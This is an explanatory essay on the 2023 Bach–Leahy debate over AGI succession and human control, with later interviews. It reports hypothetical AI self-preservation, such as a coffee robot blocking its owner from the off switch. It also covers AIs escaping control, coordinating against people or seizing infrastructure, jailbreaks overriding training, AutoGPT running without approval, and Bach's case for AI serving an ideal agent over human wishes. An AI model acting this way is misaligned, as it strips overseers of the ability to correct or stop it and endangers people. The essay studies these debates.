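# Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy on AI succession and human control: the 2023 debate

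## The debate and the two speakers

In June 2023 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk published a 91-minute debate between Joscha Bach, a German cognitive scientist, and Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture. They discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Both thought it was coming. Bach regarded AGI as a likely next stage in the development of life and mind, and doubted that regulation could stop it. Leahy thought it would probably destroy humanity unless people made a special effort to steer its development.

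### What the terms mean

AGI is measured against human ability, while superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. According to the summary in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy on AI risk* (2023), the audio edition of the debate, Leahy worried that even a modestly superhuman intelligence could upset the existing order if its aims conflicted with people's, so his case did not depend on superintelligence.

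Alignment means making an AI's aims fit what people want or value. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 184 Connor Leahy Transcript* (2025), an interview two years after the debate, Leahy described an aligned system as one that is wise and kind towards humanity. He gave an example of misalignment on the podcast Clearer Thinking, in the same week as the debate. Someone tells a robot to fetch coffee as fast as possible, and the robot smashes through a wall and runs over the cats on its way to the machine. It does this because its aim leaves out nearly everything its owner cares about, not because it is malicious.

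Bach also used the word in a second sense. In The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, a long interview from later that summer, he wanted artificial agents to "self-align", by which he meant using their own moral judgement to work out which purposes to share with others. Leahy's usage makes human wishes the standard a machine has to meet, while Bach's refers to a standard that people and machines would both have to discover. A listener who hears the two men agree that AI should be "aligned" may therefore think their views were closer than they were.

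Human control is people's ability to decide whether, when and how to build advanced AI, and to direct, correct or stop it. An AI can be aligned without being under human control, as a benevolent machine that nobody can switch off would be. A company might also firmly control a system whose aims are bad.

AI succession is the replacement of humans by artificial minds as the main shapers of the future. It could happen without human extinction, since people might live on in comfort while machines made all the important decisions. An engineered plague that killed everyone and left no artificial minds behind would not count as succession.

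"Succession" is a label for the subject of the debate, and there is no sign that either speaker used it. The word does not appear in the show's title, summary or chapter headings, or in the remarks that viewers quoted. Leahy spoke of winning and losing, and Bach spoke of "mind children", meaning artificial minds regarded as humanity's descendants. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used that phrase as the title of a 1988 book.

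### The two speakers

Bach grew up in East Germany, which he talked about in Manifold's *Joscha Bach*. He took a master's degree in computer science and a doctorate in cognitive science, then held research posts at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Program for Evolutionary Dynamics, according to the podcast notes for *On Constructing Reality with Joscha Bach*. His best-known technical work is MicroPsi, a cognitive architecture, which is a design for a whole mind in which perception, memory, motives and emotions work together. He also wrote a book on the approach, *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*.

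Bach later became vice president of research at the AI Foundation, the title Fridman used to introduce him in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Joscha Bach* episode. His Clearer Thinking biography says he moved from a San Francisco startup to Intel Labs as a principal researcher. By early 2023 he was a research fellow at the Thistledown Foundation, according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 083*.

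Bach was at least as interested in consciousness as in intelligence. On Intel's podcast, he compared the mind to an orchestra that can play without a conductor because each player picks up patterns from its neighbours. The conductor's purpose, he said, is "to create coherence in the mind". Coherence here is the ability to act consistently on shared aims. Bach also applied the idea to societies, complaining in the debate that "our civilization is not very coherent" and comparing it to an irresponsible child.

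Leahy came to the subject from building language models. He co-founded EleutherAI, which the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI* describes as "a grassroots collective of researchers" working to open up AI research. The group began in 2020 and trained large language models of the kind OpenAI kept private, then released them for anyone to download.

Leahy had also been on Machine Learning Street Talk before, while working as an engineer at the German company Aleph Alpha. The notes to that episode contain much of what he would argue against Bach: that alignment is "philosophy with a deadline", that AI will go wrong by default, and that AGI resembles climate change with harder problems, a shorter deadline and worse consequences. In 2022 he co-founded Conjecture to work on AI safety, including interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. He led the company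 until 2026, according to his Modern CTO Podcast biography.

Leahy had helped to release powerful models to the public, and Bach had spent much of his career asking what a mind is, so the two do not fit the usual picture of a builder arguing with a worrier. Bach approached AGI as an event in the history of minds. At the start of the debate he called it "one of the most exciting developments in the history of philosophy".

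### Spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to human existence, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which called on laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Philosopher & The News' *John Naughton & The AI Hype* lists Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

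Opponents of regulation were organising their replies. Technology Liberation Front's *Who's Afraid of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023) features a podcast from 12 June whose topics included "the flurry of joint letters" and a looming "war on computation". On 22 June, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued before a sold-out hall in Toronto that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against them (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Bach and Leahy's video came out between the two, on 19 June.

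Bach thought AGI would "very likely" arrive within the lifetimes of those present and "quite possibly very soon", and he did not argue that current systems were overrated. His dispute with Leahy therefore differed from the one in Toronto, as the two men were free to argue about what people could do about AGI and what would count as a good result.

### The recording

Tim Scarfe runs the podcast and YouTube channel Machine Learning Street Talk. Three days before the debate video appeared, MetaFilter's *Large Street Talk Models* (2023) recommended the show for its recent interviews with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the linguist Noam Chomsky and Rob Miles, who explains AI alignment on his own channel. Scarfe also took part in the debate, since Leahy named "Tim" among the people he did not want AI to kill, along with Bach, Leahy's mother and Leahy himself.

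The show's hosts belonged to neither camp. In notes to a 2024 episode, they used the phrase "quite extreme" to describe both belief in existential risk from AGI and effective accelerationism, the movement to build AI as fast as possible. The notes appear in Goodpods' *Top 10 Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) Episodes*.

The show had already put out a poor-quality live version of the debate before it released the video of 19 June. Its description of Machine Learning Street Talk's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy [HQ VERSION]* (2023) opens with an apology and the promise of "a big improvement". The audio podcast followed on 20 June as episode 122. The producers warned that Bach's sound was still bad for the first ten minutes, which include some of his opening statement.

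According to the published chapter times, a three-minute introduction was followed by eleven minutes on the speakers' different perspectives on AGI, nine on why it matters, and thirteen on existential risk and the future of humanity. At 36 minutes the speakers turned briefly to coordination in society, and then to the possible futures of AGI. The next chapter, "Coherence and alignment", lasted more than 24 minutes, over a quarter of the whole and nearly twice as long as any other. The speakers then spent ten minutes on values before discussing merging with AI, the limits of alignment and whether intelligence can keep scaling up. They began their closing statements at 1:26.

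Bach and Leahy spent most of the debate on how minds and societies hold together and whether people could act jointly, which left little time for the technical and political questions that filled the open letters. The chapter "The limits of AI alignment" lasted 52 seconds. No chapter heading mentions regulation, although the two held opposing views on it, according to the summary.

### The summary and the sharper exchanges

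The show published the recording with a five-paragraph summary and a link to a full transcript. The summary makes the debate sound collegial. It ends by describing both men as optimistic about the possibility of beneficial AGI, hopeful about shared purposes and better coordination, and agreed that much is uncertain. According to the summary, Bach thinks harmonious coexistence between people and AGI is possible, but that global control is unrealistic and nobody can write down "human values" in a form that holds for everyone. It describes Leahy as seeing coexistence as the ideal and expecting it to take a great deal of work. He also thinks regulation is worth exploring and that people may find values most of them endorse, even if they differ on others.

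Leahy's words were harsher than the summary suggests. A viewer's comment under the video lists timed quotations, eight from Leahy and seven from Bach. At 37 minutes Leahy told Bach, "By default, humanity ends in ruin." The summary says that the default outcome "likely leads to an undesirable scenario". At 56 minutes Leahy said that if people had no control over where AI is going, then "you should go spend time with your family until it's over". The Inside View's host later read Bach another of Leahy's lines, which is not on the viewer's list. Leahy had agreed that it would be good if everyone had a pocket AGI that was fully aligned with human values, but he said that somebody would have to work out how to build it, and "if you don't do that, you die, Joscha, you die".

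Still, the summary has a basis. In his closing statement, Leahy said that he liked the outcomes Bach liked, and that living beside a "beautiful nice AGI" would be awesome. He objected that the world does not get there by default. The summary does not convey how much weight he put on "by default", which for him was the difference between having a future and having none. It also omits a point of agreement. It attributes to Bach the view that general intelligence emerges from civilization and that individuals cannot reach it alone, but at 38 minutes Leahy said something very similar, that much of human intelligence sits in social networks, tools and culture.

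The viewer's list also needs to be read with care. Its wording looks like uncorrected speech recognition. For example, Leahy warns of an AGI that "does not care a couple of cosmopolitan life on earth", where he presumably said that it would not care about such life. A few quotations lack context. In one, Bach appears to fear that an AI that says racist or sexist things will have an extremely bad influence on society. A minute earlier he had been describing how group dynamics and incentives shape the opinions of various groups, so he was probably voicing one group's worry. The viewer picked memorable lines, which favours a speaker as blunt as Leahy. The list makes the general course of the debate clear enough, but the exact phrasing is less certain.

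### Reactions and a longer interview

Commenters on the video disagreed mostly about the speakers' manners. One praised Bach for speaking with empathy and respect, and thought that people stop listening to speakers who lack them. Another called Leahy "annoying and standoffish" and accused him of brushing topics aside instead of exploring them. Others enjoyed both men. One noticed that they "seem to agree on quite a lot", and one thought that the show should call such events discussions, not debates. These few comments come from people who chose to write them, so they are weak evidence of how the wider audience received the arguments.

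Michaël Trazzi, who hosts the podcast The Inside View and had already interviewed Leahy, had a different complaint, that the debate was "quite short". He invited Bach to continue it, and the two recorded for more than three hours in a group house in Berkeley. They recorded in late July 2023 at the earliest, and probably not long after. Trazzi began with a tweet from "a few days ago" in which Bach had called *Barbie* a far better film than *Oppenheimer*, and both films opened on 21 July. However, Trazzi remembered the debate as "maybe a few months ago".

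Trazzi promised at the start that this would not be another debate, but he pressed Bach on timing, delay and the odds of disaster. He also returned to Leahy's "you die, Joscha" because he did not think Bach had "really replied" to it. Bach now had time to reply, and to explain at length the view of life and agency behind his arguments.

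## Bach's case: AGI as a next stage of life

Bach's argument starts from the claim that a single human being is not generally intelligent. He told The Inside View that nobody could work out the nature of language and representation alone in one lifetime, and that he depended on more than a thousand years of thinkers who had left traces he could read. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*, from the same summer, he gave the example of logic, saying that Aristotle got perhaps 80% of a formal logic right and that people who reason professionally today build on later logicians such as Frege and Tarski. For that reason, he found it hard to say where a language model's imitation of reasoning stops and real reasoning begins.

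On this view AGI is more a new part of the civilization that already does most of the thinking than a rival individual. In the debate, according to Machine Learning Street Talk, Bach suggested that AGI might spread into every part of the world, including human minds and bodies. He told Trazzi that humanity is currently closer to a biofilm than to a global brain, because its sciences and ways of thinking have drifted too far apart. AI might help people begin to act coherently if everyone could ask a private "truth GPT" how a purchase or a business decision would affect the species. But a machine that has absorbed a civilization's knowledge may have no further use for that civilization, and the claim about collective intelligence doesn't rule this out.

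### Why a world without AGI is not safe

Bach also denied that people could keep what they have by not building AGI. He compared humanity to locusts, which are normally harmless grasshoppers. Once enough of them start breeding and eating at full speed, the rest have to join in or lose out, and together they destroy their own food supply for years. He thought people were in the same position with technology, because a country that chose to live sustainably would fall behind those that did not. Bach invited listeners to correct his biology. Crowding sets off the change in locusts, not a mutation as he supposed, but his comparison does not depend on this detail.

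Bach told Fridman that delayed effects make the problem worse. Some damage reaches people only generations later and keeps growing after they stop causing it, so a civilization may already have gone too far when it notices the danger. He took this idea from the Club of Rome, which commissioned the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*. He expected a crash, thought extinction possible, and suspected that "if humanity continues, it'll be due to AI".

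Trazzi asked Bach how likely it was that half of humanity would die within 50 years from causes other than AI. "I cannot put any numbers on this," Bach said. He told Fridman he had no high hopes of humanity lasting another million years, but a thirty-year pause would make almost no difference on that scale. A collapse is an argument against delaying AI only if it is likely to come soon. Bach did suggest it was close, saying people might not sustain technology for many more decades, and another AI winter (a long slump in funding and progress) might take away their last chance to build AI. He supported this only with general remarks about how fragile modern society is. He also thought technological civilization was more likely to end than the species, and a collapse with survivors is a weaker argument against delay than extinction would be.

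### Agency, identity and consciousness

Bach cared more about preserving agency, which he defined as the ability to change the future, than about preserving the human species. Living things use agency to survive. They build complexity to hold off entropy, the tendency of ordered things to run down. Artificial minds would also face entropy, so Bach expected them to build complexity to survive as living things do, perhaps together with people.

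Bach treated personal identity as a useful fiction. In his view, the brain constructs a story about a person, which lets the organism learn from past decisions and take responsibility for future ones. He told Fridman that consciousness "doesn't have an identity, it's a law". On this view, consciousness occurs whenever matter processes information in the right arrangement, and one person's consciousness differs from another's only in its contents. If Bach was right, consciousness could run on materials other than neurons.

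This gave him an unusual picture of uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer. He imagined an artificial system so responsive to a person that the two come to share a mental state. The mind then gradually moves into the larger medium, without a synapse-by-synapse scan of the brain. Fridman asked whether he would press a button that did this and ended his present sense of identity. Bach said he would, setting aside his responsibilities to his wife, children and friends.

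Trazzi suspected that Bach's argument amounted to saying that people are already dead, so it does not matter if AI kills them. Bach replied that someone who gives up the fiction of identity loses the fear of death. His theory weakens one reason for minding death, that a lasting self ends, but it leaves other reasons in place. Killing a person still prevents the experiences that would have followed and can leave children without a parent, whether or not a continuous self ever existed. Bach's exception for his family suggests that he gave these reasons some weight.

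### The longest game

Bach's standard for judging the future was the "longest game", which means acting so that agency and complexity last as long as possible. He gave Fridman the example of a tumour, which plays a shorter game than the body it grows in and usually dies when it has destroyed that body. The longest game also requires "doing interesting stuff", so a stable but dull future would not qualify.

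This is why he told Trazzi that AGI should align with the best possible agent rather than with people, whom he called "transient and egotistical and stupid". Bach called this agent God, after Thomas Aquinas. He used "god" to mean a model of agency that many brains share, not a supernatural being, and "God" to mean what would emerge if everybody made the best decisions. He believed that people and machines could each discover what such an agent would do. Human values change with circumstances. Bach said that Genghis Khan's values served him well but that nobody could succeed with them for long today. On this view, an AI that kept to present human wishes would preserve values that ought to keep changing.

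Bach used the prisoner's dilemma to explain why agents would cooperate. Two criminals get short sentences if both keep silent, but each does better by betraying the other, so both talk and both do worse. One remedy is a regulator, such as the traffic police, whom drivers fund through taxes to make them keep to a speed limit. Another is to repeat the game, because each player then has to consider what the other will do next time. Bach said that in an infinite game "you should basically never defect".

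He gave no payoffs. The numbers below are an illustration, not his.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the other player does. Now suppose that the two meet again and again, and that each counts the next round *w* times as much as the present one, with *w* between 0 and 1. Both cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating gets

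3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − *w* shows that cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, or *w* ≥ 1/2, which means the next round must count at least half as much as this one. At *w* = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At *w* = 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 5.25.

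The result depends on the threat of punishment. If a defector gets *x* in each round after the betrayal, the condition becomes 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *xw*. Full punishment means *x* = 1 and gives the answer above. If the victim can punish only weakly and *x* = 2, the next round has to count at least two-thirds as much as this one. If the victim cannot punish at all and has to go on cooperating, *x* = 5, and the defector collects 5 a round instead of 3 however much the future counts. Cooperation fails whenever *x* is 3 or more, as it would be for a machine that does just as well without the people it has betrayed.

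Repeated games also have many equilibria, which are patterns of play that no player gains by abandoning alone. In one, both sides always defect. In another, the weaker player always cooperates and the stronger one defects every second round, with any departure from this pattern leading to permanent defection. The stronger player averages 4 and the weaker 1.5, so both do better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection. The arrangement holds if the next round counts about 0.85 as much as the current one. Such a game could continue indefinitely even though its terms are poor for the weaker side.

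Trazzi pointed out that human lives are finite, so a player might gain by defecting against someone in the last months of life. Bach answered that the purpose of the game is to project agency into the future, through children or a future for consciousness on Earth. This answer removes the last round by treating the player as a family line, or as life as a whole. But a selfish individual still needs a reason to care about that larger player, and the mathematics does not provide one.

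Bach told Trazzi that AI would cooperate because it could work out that this was the right thing, not because of "transactionality", so his case did not ultimately rely on punishment. He thought that minds freed from their limits would reach nearly the same outlook wherever they started. His hopes for coexistence depend heavily on this claim, which he asserted more than he argued for. He still concluded cautiously that a mind that could love people "might decide to keep us around".

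### Photosynthesis and the 90% objection

Trazzi asked whether Bach would let his wife and children die if a thousand AGIs with richer experience came into being. Bach answered with a thought experiment about the early Earth, when life was mostly biofilms and organisms that lived on chemical gradients around undersea vents. Some bacteria start to photosynthesise. A clever neighbour foresees that they will displace many of its kind and proposes a delay of a few billion years. If the delay had lasted for ever, animals and people would never have existed. Bach added that the older forms did not die out, since the vents are still full of them.

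Bach told Fridman a version in which fungi get together to slow and regulate photosynthesis. Fungi evolved much later than photosynthesis, and the cyanobacteria that he mentioned to Trazzi as surviving from the old world were the first organisms to produce oxygen through photosynthesis. The argument still works with any displaced organism.

Trazzi liked the analogy and said that for a moment it made him want to go forward, but he objected to the odds. He thought AGI might have a 10% chance of turning out well by default, perhaps only 1%. He argued that a bacterium would not press a button that had a 10% chance of producing the new kind of life and a 90% chance of killing everyone.

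Bach replied by describing Fangorn, the forest in *The Lord of the Rings*, as a slow, large-scale intelligence, and then asked what humans do for life on Earth. He said that from the planet's point of view they are at best something like a tapeworm, and that while they remain they will prevent other intelligent species from emerging. Trazzi said that he wanted a transhuman future too, and that going more slowly would make it more likely. Bach answered that he himself was not important, and that Trazzi was likely to lock in a much worse future with more suffering.

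This does not answer the objection. The harm people do to other species has no bearing on whether the 90% is right, and a gamble can be bad even if the prize is great. Bach could have rejected the figure, since he had said earlier in the interview that AGI wiping out humanity in an adversarial act was "possible, but it's not super likely", and that a disaster which left no life behind was "extremely unlikely". The closest he came to giving a reason was his later remark that evolution mostly produces more complexity, and that complex systems tend to reduce friction, including violence. That may be true over billions of years, but many species died out in that time.

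The two men also disagreed about what would count as failure. Judged by the longest game, a planet of flourishing artificial minds could be a success even without people on it, while a sterile planet would be a total failure. Bach had written on Twitter that he did not want to die, but wanted our mind children to live "even more". When Trazzi asked whether he cared about them more than his own children, Bach said that he cared about all his children, but that he would leave decisions to the artificial ones "only if we make the AI right".

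### Golems and the case for conscious AI

That condition mattered to Bach, whose optimism was qualified. He called himself a "longtermist doomer who thinks AGI is good" because he expected smarter minds to take over many human decisions but still favored building them. He took Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings seriously. Yudkowsky is best known for arguing that AI will kill everyone, and Bach told Fridman that the usual counterarguments did not convince him. Effective accelerationists hoped that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. Bach called this a beautiful position but suspected it was wrong, because he expected AIs to merge into one.

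He called current systems "golems", after the clay servant of Jewish legend that follows the script its maker puts under its tongue. He told Trazzi that golems with the wrong script might make things worse, and people might have trouble stopping them. Asked whether AIs would make the right decisions by default, he said no: "By default, we first get stupid AI". He told Fridman that machines might gain control of processes that life depends on, and that people might then be unable to intervene. He also feared a war among AIs and human players in which "the planet gets basically formatted" before anything interesting could grow again.

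Bach accepted that AI needs safety protocols like those in biotechnology, and he wanted to begin with something small, about as capable as a cat and with limited resources. He most feared that AI would arrive without consciousness or self-awareness, like a golem that carries out its task with "nobody home". He hoped that a conscious agent could question its script and work out what purposes it shared with others. He told Trazzi that research into these shared purposes was the most important AI safety work in the world, and that it was not happening.

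The philosopher Thomas Metzinger feared that building superhuman minds would create superhuman suffering. Bach disagreed. He told Fridman that suffering arises when one part of the mind keeps sending pain signals to another part that cannot improve, and that an AI able to change its own workings would soon fix this. He conceded that "soon" might feel long to a mind that runs much faster than ours.

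Bach's own example of Genghis Khan shows the weak point in his case for conscious AI. The Khan was conscious, understood other people well enough to practise complicated politics, and killed enormous numbers of them. Consciousness may be necessary for moral judgement without making it likely. Bach also admitted on Manifold that he did not yet have a good way to tell real conscious experience from a convincing fake, so a laboratory that built a conscious AI might not know it.

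### His views from 2024 to 2026

Bach, then AI strategist at Liquid AI, was still discussing the longest game in 2024, in The Trajectory's episode *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*. He was the last guest in a series of interviews about which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. The host, Daniel Faggella, calls such an intelligence a "worthy successor". The premise of the series is close to what Bach had told Trazzi, that people should care about what kind of mind comes after them.

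In organism.earth's *How a Spiritual Worldview Explains Consciousness* (2025), Bach called his view of life "cyber animism". He described life as self-organizing software that runs on biological hardware, and said that cultures that see spirits in living things may have been roughly right. In Lifeboat Foundation's *Joscha Bach & Anders Sandberg* (2026), he and Sandberg, a futurist, discussed whether AI could become morally wiser than people or join them in a larger collective intelligence.

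By 2026 Bach had also founded the California Institute for Machine Consciousness and begun the research he had found missing in 2023. Rutt, the institute's chairman emeritus, interviewed him in *EP 334 Worldviews*. Bach now had a more definite proposal about what consciousness does. He compared it to the consensus algorithm of a blockchain, which lets many computers agree on a single record of who owns what. Each region of the brain models part of the world, and consciousness may make these models fit together. He thought that a cat probably needs such a mechanism, but that a Waymo driverless car does not, because its training has already made its behaviour consistent.

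The Waymo example makes his fear of unconscious AI more concrete. It also fits poorly with his remark to Trazzi that self-aware, conscious AI was a "near certainty", since engineers have little reason to build consciousness if they can get what they want without it.

Bach had also become more doubtful about explaining motives through physics. In 2023 he had suggested that the purpose of agency might be to minimize free energy (roughly, to keep surprise low), an idea from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. He told Rutt that this might describe life or agency in the limit, but not a person who wants coffee or is looking for a partner. If he is right, an agent can pursue ordinary aims without caring about the longest game.

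Rutt did not ask about extinction, and Bach offered no new estimate of the risk. Bach still defined God as the best agent that people could form together, but he now built up to it from families, villages and companies. He also wanted evidence from daily life. He said that someone who cannot run a good family has very little business telling humanity what to do, and that people who claim to serve a higher purpose should ask whether they are harming or helping those around them.

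## Leahy's case: human survival depends on steering AI

Leahy's argument started from people he knew. He did not want his mother, Scarfe, Bach or himself to die, and he thought no cosmic process outweighed this. According to quotations a viewer posted under Machine Learning Street Talk's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy* (2023), he dismissed "the unfolding of thermodynamic and efficient processes" and said he cared about his friends and family having fun.

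This premise would be very thin as a complete moral theory, because it gives no guidance on how to weigh one person's interests against another's or on what people owe to strangers and animals. Trazzi, who defended it to Bach on The Inside View, understood Leahy to be making a more modest claim, that people will dislike pain whatever moral theory they build, and so will share a few basic judgements despite their other disagreements. On this reading, the premise can be used to test theories. If an argument about entropy or evolution implies that everyone's death would be acceptable, it must contain a mistake, even if nobody has found it yet, just as a proof that 1 = 2 must. Bach objected that preferences can change and that stating one does not settle a moral question.

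The premise counts against an AI that kills people now alive, but it gives no reason to object to a slow succession in which everyone lives out a natural life while machines gradually take over from their descendants. Leahy turned to that possibility later.

### Why ruin is the default

Leahy told Bach that ruin is the default outcome for any intelligent species that cannot coordinate, become coherent and act on its values, "whatever those values might be". The two men used "coherence" in much the same way. Bach hoped that AI would help people become coherent, but Leahy thought people needed to coordinate well enough to survive building AI.

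Leahy called AGI the latest step in a chain, and said that many of the arguments about it also applied to nuclear war. A calculation, which is not Leahy's, shows why a chain of such dangers is worse than any one of them. If a species has a 1% risk of destroying itself each year, its chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its chance of surviving five centuries is below 1%. Any constant yearly risk eventually leads to ruin, but if the species halves its 1% risk every fifty years, its chance of surviving forever is about 37%.

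The claim that a species will come to ruin if it never reduces its risk is close to arithmetic. Whether humanity is reducing its risk, and how much AGI adds to it, are questions of fact. People have gone eighty years without using nuclear weapons in war, which is some evidence that they can manage a dangerous technology, but a reckless species could have the same record through luck.

Leahy expected AGI, unlike a bomb, to have aims. He set out this part of the argument in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). He argued that people, rather than chimpanzees, control the planet because people are more intelligent. The human brain is small and runs on about 20 watts, but machines need not share those limits, so they can become smarter than people. More energy, resources and knowledge will help a machine pursue any goal, and by default a very intelligent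 machine will disempower anyone in its way. In Leahy's example, a coffee-fetching robot would stop its owner from reaching the off switch, even without a will to live, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off.

The comparison with chimpanzees is empirical and rests on a single case, since only one species has built a technological civilization. The claim that a system with goals will seek resources is conceptual, because it follows from what it means to pursue a goal effectively. However, it applies only if the system pursues its goals consistently and those goals do not take into account people's wish to be able to stop it. Whether training produces such systems is also an empirical question.

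Spencer Greenberg, the host, asked whether an intelligent AI wouldn't know what its owner meant. Leahy replied that the problem was whether it cared. ChatGPT could explain its makers' intentions quite well, but a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's training) made it ignore them. Engineers could not find and fix the fault directly, because a neural network is a list of billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read. Jailbreaks were good evidence that the training methods of 2023 did not reliably instil aims, but weaker evidence that the models had dangerous aims of their own.

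Leahy thought AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent. He asked Greenberg to imagine a thousand copies of a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, each reasoning ten times as fast as a person. They would never sleep, have no mercy, and be under orders to make as much money as possible. He thought they could probably destroy the world, or at least start a third world war. Together they would do as many hours of thinking as 30,000 von Neumanns working eight hours a day. But faster thinking does not speed up factories or laboratory experiments by the same amount, so it is hard to know how much power the machines would gain.

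In the debate, Leahy added that AIs with arbitrary values might act together against humanity "because they can actually coordinate". Copies of one program could well share their aims. AIs with different aims would still have to settle their conflicts, and being good at that doesn't mean they would exclude humans from the agreement. Leahy must also assume that people would have too little to offer, or too little power to retaliate, to be included.

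Leahy disliked giving detailed scenarios, because critics would refute one detail and then dismiss the whole danger. When Greenberg pressed him, he sketched two broad possibilities. AIs might improve their own software and quickly seize computers and infrastructure, or they might replace human labour and confuse everyone with convincing fake people. His reluctance was reasonable, since the general argument does not depend on any one scenario, but avoiding detail also left little that anyone could check in advance.

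### The exchange with Rohin Shah

In December 2022, Leahy had explained why he expected sudden changes in a written discussion with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. They discussed the "sharp left turn", the point at which an AI's abilities rapidly extend to new areas but its good behaviour does not. Leahy disliked the name because it suggested a scheming machine, and he did not think the turn required deception.

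Leahy argued that skills and values generalise differently. An AI that can drive many kinds of red car will probably manage a blue one, and training on many tasks favours general skills that work on new ones. Nothing similar gives an AI the right values. A weak system with a slightly wrong idea of human happiness may behave well because it has few options. Once it can hook everybody up to "super heroin", the same idea leads to disaster, and people would have had no warning from its earlier behaviour.

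Leahy gave two reasons for expecting this to happen fast. The first was precautionary, since nobody could rule out a sudden jump in AI capability and a jump would be catastrophic. The second was that people went from farming to spaceflight in a very short time by evolutionary standards, thanks to larger brains, then language and culture, then better methods of thinking. AIs could improve in all three ways without a skull to limit their size. He expected several jumps, each starting when a system became smart enough to use a new way of improving itself.

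Shah accepted much of this, including that an AI could use its intelligence to become more intelligent, but not that its goals would definitely go wrong. He thought the outcome would depend on the AI's aims when people could no longer check its decisions. If people had aligned it well enough by then, it would try to stay aligned as it grew smarter. Shah also thought that an AI would have to be coherent to take over the world, and that getting from an incoherent system to one that dangerous would take at least a year. During that time, trained teams with better tools could spot and correct bad behaviour.

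Leahy expected less than a year. He also complained that Shah took for granted the tools his story needed, when only a few hundred people were working on the problem and they still could not interpret existing models. He said that seeing a fault does not mean knowing how to fix it, and gave the example of a model that keeps confusing lilac with violet. Shah suggested fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, but Leahy doubted that this would work robustly in every case. Shah thought that was the wrong test for the models of the time. He preferred to judge progress by whether developers could correct a model that already had the knowledge to do better.

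Leahy gave a 90% chance that AI would escape human control and cause extinction or something similar. Shah thought it less likely than not. They disagreed mainly about the order of events. Leahy expected a jump to put AIs beyond human management before they were as coherent as people, while Shah expected coherence to develop slowly enough for people to notice it. Leahy's precautionary point that nobody can rule out a jump is a good reason to worry, but it does not help decide between their views or show that disaster is 90% likely.

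### Hope and cognitive emulation

Despite this estimate, Leahy did not think control was impossible. He told Greenberg that if the greatest physicists dropped string theory and worked on neural networks, they would understand the networks "in ten years or something". He also wanted to live beside a benevolent AGI, but he complained that hardly anyone was doing the work that would make it possible.

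Conjecture's own attempt was called cognitive emulation, or CoEm. The company wanted to build AI that reasons in humanlike steps, so that its makers could follow how it reached an answer and know beforehand what it could not do. They would use it within those limits.

AutoGPT, a program popular in spring 2023, is an example of what Leahy wanted to avoid. It ran GPT-4 in a loop, asking the model for a plan, carrying out the first step, and feeding the result back with a request for the next. Leahy told it to do some impressive science. It searched the web, opened a page on cancer research, saved a note that a class of compounds looked promising, and began looking for papers. He approved every command himself, but the program also had a mode that skipped this check. He said he expected such systems to end the world, though he thought the existing version was too weak to be dangerous. AutoGPT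 displayed its plans in plain English, but this did not make the model that wrote them any easier to understand. Cognitive emulation would have had to make the reasoning itself understandable.

Leahy's thousand von Neumanns raise a difficulty for the proposal. If human-level machines become dangerous when copied and sped up, keeping each one at human level is not enough. Their makers would also have to limit how many run, how fast they think and what they can do. The proposal's promise of known limits therefore mattered more than the machines' resemblance to human thought.

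It is unclear how far Conjecture got with the idea. In Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy* (2026), Leahy discussed how people might one day control advanced AI but did not mention the idea.

### From building to campaigning

Leahy moved into politics gradually. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he took part in the first AI Safety Summit in 2023 and has testified before Canada's House of Commons. He had already abandoned EleutherAI's open-release policy in favor of closed-source work at Conjecture. On Clearer Thinking, he warned that there would be no off switch once powerful systems were running on hobbyists' computers around the world.

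He and Gabriel Alfour, a colleague at Conjecture, then wrote "The Compendium", a long document on the risk of extinction from AI. Leahy discussed it in *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode that also covered the motives of AI companies, open-source AI and the need for a science of intelligence. The two also presented it in Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Compendium* (2025), where they warned of "intelligence domination", meaning that a sufficiently advanced AI could subordinate humanity.

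In 2026 Leahy stepped down as Conjecture's chief executive. He is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. He had appeared on ControlAI's podcast while still running Conjecture, in *Avoiding Extinction with Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy*.

Leahy described the plan on Modern CTO. A law would make it a crime to try to build superintelligence, even if the attempt failed, just as it is a crime to try to build a nuclear bomb. Governments would also regulate the steps toward it, above all the use of AI to build better AI. The United States and China would each verify that the other was complying. Leahy would leave many other AI systems alone, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

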